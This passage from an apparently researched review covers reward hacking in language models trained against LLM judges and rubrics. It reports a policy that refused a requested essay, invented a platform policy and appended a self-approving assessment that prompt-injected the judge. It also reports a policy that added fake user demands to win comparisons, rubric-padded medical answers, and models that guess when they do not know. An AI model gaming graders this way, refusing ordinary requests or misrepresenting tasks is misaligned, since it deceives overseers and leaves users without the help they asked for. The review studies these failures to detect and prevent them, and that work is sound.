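The team then used each finished judge as the reward for training policies, starting from the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Throughout training, they scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and the reference judge.

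With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak reference score and delayed the fall, but even the largest didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

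With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Anyone who looked only at the curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem, because the reference score had improved too.

### What the high-scoring answers contained

The team then read the answers. One prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that help people succeed. The Llama policy declined, citing a platform policy. After marking the end of its response, it added an assessment that approved of the refusal. It also made up a policy text that banned this kind of essay. The researchers inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

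The reference judge gave the refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and noted that the answer had "no adversarial content". The trick is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions or false context in material that a model should only read or grade. Here, the model being trained found the injection by trial and error, without anyone writing it.

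The judges had some protection against this. Policies in a preliminary study had already produced manipulative answers, so the judge prompt marked where the answer began and ended. It also instructed the judge to rate any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. After discovering the refusals, the team reworded and restructured the prompt several times and added rules aimed at this pattern. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, still didn't detect it, even though OpenAI had trained that model with prompt injection in mind.

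Judges can also fail in simpler ways. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept answers with no content. However, a newer Qwen judge accepted one such answer on only 1.5% of problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026).

### How Arena-Hard produces a score

Arena-Hard is a popular way to measure chat quality without paying people to vote. Li, Chiang and colleagues built the first version from 200,000 requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They sorted the requests into 4,000 topics and used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven qualities each one had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They then sampled two high-scoring requests from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500.

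The tested model answers every request, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the benchmark runs each comparison twice with the order swapped. A statistical model then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline})=\sigma(\theta_{\text{model}}-\theta_{\text{baseline}}+\gamma\cdot z)$$

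Here $\theta$ is a model's strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The optional last term, called style control, estimates how much of the preference comes from differences $z$ in length, headings, bold text and lists, so that the published score can exclude their effect.

One evaluation cost about $20. With style control, the benchmark's ranking of 20 chat models had a correlation of 0.986 with a ranking based on human votes. Li and colleagues also tried to game the score by instructing Llama-3.1-70B to give more detail. Its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control the detailed version scored slightly below the normal one.

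These are good reasons to trust the benchmark for comparing ordinary chatbots. But the 20 models had not gone through hundreds of training steps that favored answers a judge overrates, and the attempts to game the benchmark involved only length and formatting. Style control can't correct for an invented policy, because none of its variables measure whether an answer is honest about the task.

Researchers still use such benchmarks to show that training on open-ended tasks has worked. For example, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports the results of its judge-based training as scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that its policies cheated, but these scores alone can't rule it out.

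### A different judge with the same weakness

Arena-Hard-V2, the version that Liu and colleagues used, has 500 hard prompts, many about software or math, and 250 creative writing prompts. The table shows scores with style control for the two Llama policies and some well-known models, all from 2025. The baseline, which scores 50% by definition, was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and OpenAI's o3-mini for hard prompts.

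| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The third row is the policy that refused the essay. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error, but a model with 8 billion parameters shouldn't score near this group. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2024) lists the same Llama model before this training at 18.3% on an older version of the benchmark. That version had a different judge, baseline and set of prompts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4.1, the judge in these tests, rated the refusing policy well above its own creative writing.

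The pairwise judge in the second row compared two answers at a time instead of scoring each one alone, and each answer's reward was its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. When asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video, the resulting policy did write one, but it then restated the user's request with new demands about headings and exact wording that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 treated these demands as the user's and marked down o3-mini's answer for not meeting them. Without style control, this policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, higher than every other model.

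Arena-Hard appeared to be a fairly independent test. Its judge was GPT-4.1, while training used gpt-oss-120b and models that imitated it. It compared the policy's answers with another model's, while training scored answers individually or compared the policy's own answers with each other. Its prompts also differed from the Tulu 3 prompts used in training. Arena-Hard met the other two conditions for revealing the exploit as well, because it included many requests that the policy refused or distorted, and a grader that detected the exploit would have given those answers low marks.

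The exploit still worked after these changes because both judges could mistake text in an answer for facts about the task. Changing the scoring format or the prompts doesn't remove that flaw, and neither does switching to another judge that has it.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, and models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other standard judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the exploit would have worked on a judge from another company, which they could have tested cheaply by grading the same answers with Gemini.

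The refusing policy did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing, possibly because the judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the other two on hard prompts but not on creative writing. The hard prompts also had a different baseline, and a refusal may look worse next to working code. Writing its own answer first didn't protect GPT-4.1 from the pairwise policy. In the screenshot example, GPT-4.1 had already seen the added demands when it wrote its answer, which repeated the policy's script.

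The Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models but did not test it further. The scores in the table therefore show that a model can rank near the top by refusing to answer, but not how often this happens.

### Close agreement, different results

The judges' test scores did little to predict the problem. The team measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. Before training, the non-reasoning Qwen3-14B scored only 41.7. After training, most of the judges had similar scores.

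| Judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

The 4B distilled judge agreed with the reference slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained with the distilled judge kept their high reference scores. The two judges that scored about 86 are an even closer comparison, because both reasoned and their training differed mainly in whether they had imitated the reference judge's reasoning. Lai and colleagues' judges also had nearly equal accuracy and very different effects, but the better result in their case was a real improvement on outside tests, while the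 better-looking result here was a policy that refused to write essays.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, and that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential to this. That is accurate if the goal is a high score from the reference judge, but the experiment supports a different reading if the goal is a useful chatbot. A policy can only learn exploits that work on its training judge. When it exploits flaws that the reference judge doesn't share, the reference judge penalizes its answers. But a training judge that closely imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably picks up the same flaws, so the same exploits work on both.

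The results for different amounts of reasoning fit this explanation. The team trained versions of the 8B judge that reasoned for about 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. The reference judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned more. More reasoning could make a judge more accurate, more similar to the reference judge, or both, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Gupta and Joshi write that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge", and they list protecting the reference evaluator as an open problem.

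The non-reasoning judges were in one respect safer to experiment with, because the falling reference score revealed that something had gone wrong.

### Larger judges and larger panels

A stronger judge can reduce the damage but may not eliminate it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school math with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smallest policy's wrong answers, the one with 3 billion accepted 86%, and the one with 7 billion accepted 47%. These runs were short, though, mostly 150 to 250 steps, while the refusing policy made its sudden gains only after 700 or more.

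Judges from other model families don't reliably catch errors that the training judge misses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to judges from the Llama and Gemma families.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
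|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must agree | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even the strict panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Much of this weakness existed before training against one judge, which added 11 points. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason normally, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, so the figures come from an unusually vulnerable setup.

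On ordinary questions, judges' errors can overlap even more than Hossain and colleagues found. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. According to Hossain and colleagues, changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training doesn't remove shared errors.

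Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer worked well in Zhou's experiment, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution was not enough, because the answer it could see still influenced its result. The remedy suits math because it depends on having two final answers to compare. Two good essays about success may share almost no sentences, so a judge can't reject one because it differs from the other.

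### Reading the answers

Anyone who had asked for an essay would have noticed the refusal immediately. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs, which takes a few hours, while training a policy with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs. For an exploit this crude, reading even a handful of answers would have been more informative than the reference judge and the benchmark together.

How many answers someone has to read depends on how often the exploit appears. If it appears in a share $q$ of outputs, and the reader always recognizes it, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random outputs is

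$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of outputs with the exploit | Chance in 20 outputs | Chance in 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

The 2% row corresponds roughly to the policy that Williams and colleagues trained to mislead only a small group of susceptible users. A random sample of 20 conversations would probably have missed the misleading answers. Developers can improve their chances of finding them by also reading the answers with the highest rewards and those from just before and after a sudden jump in the score, like the one after step 700.

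Readers often don't recognize the exploit, though the formula assumes they do. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy explained each step fluently and correctly until the final sum, which it gave as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, and someone skimming for strange behavior could easily accept it too. Checking against an answer key would reveal the mistake, but most requests for advice don't have one, so the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice the error.

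## Medical and science answers trained on checklists

Few developers can pay doctors to read thousands of medical answers, but a rubric can list in advance what a good answer to each question should contain. A judge then checks one narrow point at a time, such as whether an answer names three symptoms, which should make it harder to fool than a judge that scores the whole answer at once. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. Even with a strong judge, answers met more of the criteria but got worse in ways the rubrics barely covered.

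### Two training judges and a panel

The judge gives each criterion $k$ a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A positive weight $w_k$ marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

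Suppose a rubric has a weight of 5 for sending the user to an emergency room, 3 for naming two warning signs, and −2 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that names the warning signs and avoids the drug, but never mentions the emergency room, scores $(3+2)/10=0.5$.

The team took its rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each domain had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, the same model that accepted invented policies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

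A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies with the same rubrics but played no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit wrongly.

### New credits that the whole panel rejected

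A policy can improve while also exploiting its judge. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test questions per domain. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject.

For example, suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1, and two of the three reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is

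$$\frac{3+1}{4+3+2+1}=40\%$$

The criterion with a split verdict doesn't count as exploited. A majority vote would have given 60%, so the measure is a cautious one.

| Domain | Weak judge, first to last checkpoint | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

Some of these credits are ordinary grading mistakes that training did not encourage. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria. The published figures imply that it credited about 28% in total, so roughly 37% of its credits were already wrong. That is close to the 39% at the first checkpoint, so only the later rise to 65% is evidence of exploitation.

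The same rough calculation gives 18% for the strong judge in medicine, which is in the middle of its range. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In medicine, though, the judge's ordinary mistakes alone could explain these figures.

The rate can also rise because real improvement stops. This probably contributed to the increase in medicine, where the panel's reward leveled off after about step 250 while the weak judge's kept rising. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

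The team had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 false credits, then sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a multi-part criterion although the answer met only some of the parts. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied or left incomplete, and in 29% it accepted a related statement in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

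These results depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. Their score counts recognizing passes and recognizing fails equally, and a perfect score is 100. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Because the panel and the strong judge scored almost the same, the comparison gives little reason to side with the panel when they disagree. The answers in this check also came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to satisfy a rubric.

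### A benchmark that slipped but still showed a gain

The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the policies' answers to 1,000 of the conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

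With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 1.5 points. The paper describes this as a loss of a quarter of the gain, but its scores show a loss of about a fifth. A developer who tested only the finished model would have seen an improvement of 6 points and no sign of a problem. The decline is small enough that a second run might not repeat it. The team didn't have the budget to run any configuration more than once, so its error bars account for the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training.

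### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Better judging can't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models first compared the answers using the rubrics. It then compared them without the rubrics, rating each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The team presented each pair in both orders.

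With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower overall. The overall rating fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 points in science with the strong judge, compared with 2.3 and 1.7 points with the weak judge.

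Although the judges didn't use the rubric, this comparison was not fully neutral, because the judging standards counted against the kind of answer that rubric training produces. Judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of false claims, so a long answer could be rated lower than a short one with the same share of false claims. These standards are reasonable for medical advice.

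HealthBench missed some of what the training rubrics missed. In a separate evaluation, training with the strong judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8. But on the questions where both kinds of comparison had a clear winner, the panel judging without rubrics still preferred the original model 57% of the time. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were independent of the training rubrics, but they also mostly rewarded adding content.

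### What the criteria reward

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RubricHub's rubric for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A one-sentence answer could be enough for a parent. But some of the rubric's 16 criteria require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the condition. Fewer criteria require the answer to be brief and stay on the age range.

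Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those without thinking about the patient's risk. The share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The effects on the rubric score were very unequal:

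$$0.902\times 14.9\approx +13.4,\qquad 0.086\times(-2.0)\approx -0.2$$

Answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy may therefore have made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

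These correlations don't prove that the criteria caused the decline, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how the training reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

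They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with three runs for each version of the reward. In the next table, "coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score, and "appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
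|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |

This drop appeared in all three training runs, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. In one case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

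Length alone doesn't explain the decline Mahmoud and colleagues reported, although *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes their result as "verbosity exploitation". Shortening the answers by 42% raised appropriateness by only about 1 point. Grouping the criteria worked better because a policy could no longer make up for a missed decision by adding easy facts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore attributes the decline to the weighted sum. But adding a single criterion recovered almost as much, which also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important failures. Neither grouping the criteria nor adding one brought the score close to its starting level.

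The follow-up also shows how much a comparison without rubrics depends on the judge. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra completeness to be worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore stronger in medicine than in science.

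### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They reason that a policy that has learned what the rubrics reward should write much the same answer with or without seeing the rubric.

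The first step is to put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. The second is to calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in view, and again with only the question. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer written with the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Seeing the rubric usually makes these answers more probable, so the gap is normally negative. If $\ell$ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A typical token is then about 26% less probable without the rubric, since $e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

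The comparison would mean little if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, so the team checked this for both weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel's rewards for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, so the policy was catching up with a stable target. The policy's unaided answers never scored above 0.38.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated. In every run, the gap and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, so with a weak judge it gave no reason to stop training.

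The choice of stopping point made little difference in these runs, however. Across the three policy sizes trained with the weak judge in medicine, stopping where the gap peaked would have lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's reward peaked.

The signal is convenient because it doesn't require an outside judge or the kind of search through training logs that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) automated in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. But the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

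### Leaving out criteria at random

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, the policy can learn a single template that earns credit on every question. For example, a tidy bulleted summary might always satisfy "well-organized". Yang and colleagues tested whether changing the rubric during training would help.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and rubrics from RubricHub. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions outside the training set. The *proxy–gold gap* is the difference between the two scores. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects.

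Suppose there are 100 criteria of equal weight. The training judge credits 70 of them. The gold judge rejects 32 of those 70 and credits 2 that the training judge did not. The gold judge therefore credits 40 in total, so the proxy–gold gap is 30 points and the overclaim fraction is 32%. Unlike the exploitation rate, the overclaim fraction includes old credits as well as new ones and relies on a single reference judge.

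In the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score on a difficult part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Rubric Dropout removes a random subset of criteria from the reward at each step, leaving at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

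Dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the reward favors on average, but it adds noise, mostly to answers that lead because of one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points, the first because of one criterion and the second because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. This should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues call the explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism.

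The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Apart from the peaks, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
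| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run scored 10 points higher at its peak than the best dropout run did later, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout. Dropout is still useful to a developer who can't afford a gold judge to find the peak, and it adds no grading costs.

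The smaller gains may be due to chance. Nearly all the configurations were run only once, but the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, 3 points above the run without dropout, and the second scored 23.1, just below it. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the requirement completely only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both domains and all three model sizes, but most of these results again come from single runs.

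If no criterion in the rubric penalizes irrelevant advice, dropout won't make the policy avoid it, because removing half of the criteria doesn't add the missing one. Yang and colleagues' gold judge also graded with rubrics, so their results don't show whether judges without rubrics would prefer the answers. Instead of dropout, *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training. In *EvoRS* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues revise the criteria and the way the scores are combined during training, as the policy's answers reveal weaknesses. They tested this on writing and roleplay, not on medicine or science.

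## Honesty when training grades only the result

A rubric can give credit for admitting uncertainty if someone thought to include it, but the simplest program-checked rewards give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A policy trained this way may solve more problems and still become less honest, because admitting that it is stuck never earns a reward.

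### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a chance $c$ of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess scores $c$ on average, which is higher than the score for "I don't know" unless the model is certain to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, uses this argument to explain why hallucinations (plausible false statements) persist through training that should remove them. It compares models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank answer scores nothing.

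The remedy is also familiar from exams. If a model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer has to cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $c>t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$. (The 2025 paper lists it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ and should abstain. One that is 90% sure would average $0.9-0.1\times 3=+0.6$ and should answer.

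Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a judge may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The paper's later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

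The *Nature* paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the penalty for an error, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the method, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

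Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They tested 11 models on grade-school math, medical questions and graduate-level science. Even with a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. The models were mostly older and the questions different, which may explain why the two results differ slightly.

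### Fewer refusals after training on math

Scoring rules create an incentive to guess, but showing that the incentive has an effect requires comparing the same model before and after training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made this comparison for four small Qwen and Llama models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition math problems with program-checked rewards, then tested it on questions with no answer. Some were math problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and others were factual questions such as where all the aliens are. The prompt invited the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know.

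Refusals fell for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The initial rate was already too low, so training made an existing weakness worse.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares training on this mixture with the ordinary training.

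| Model | Unanswerable math refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The first row is a clear example of a score that hides a difference in honesty. Both versions of the model got 72% on MATH-500, but one invented answers to most of the impossible problems and the other refused most of them. With unanswerable problems mixed into its training, the same model lost 5 points on grade-school math and 7 on a small set of contest problems. The smallest model didn't learn to refuse until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

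The improvement is narrower than it looks in the table. "I don't know" still received no reward on answerable problems, so the policy learned to recognize defective questions but had no incentive to abstain when it was unsure. Shi and colleagues also reported results on answerable questions only for math and science problems, not everyday facts, so the jump to 99% on factual questions may mean that the model started refusing them whether or not it knew the answer.

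### Paying for "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the exam rule with $\lambda$ as the penalty. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties on the two hardest levels of a math benchmark. The last three columns show what each copy would score per 100 questions if a wrong answer lost 0, 3 or 10 points, calculated from the published rates.

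| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, errors cost 0 | Score, errors cost 3 | Score, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 54.4 | −25.4 |
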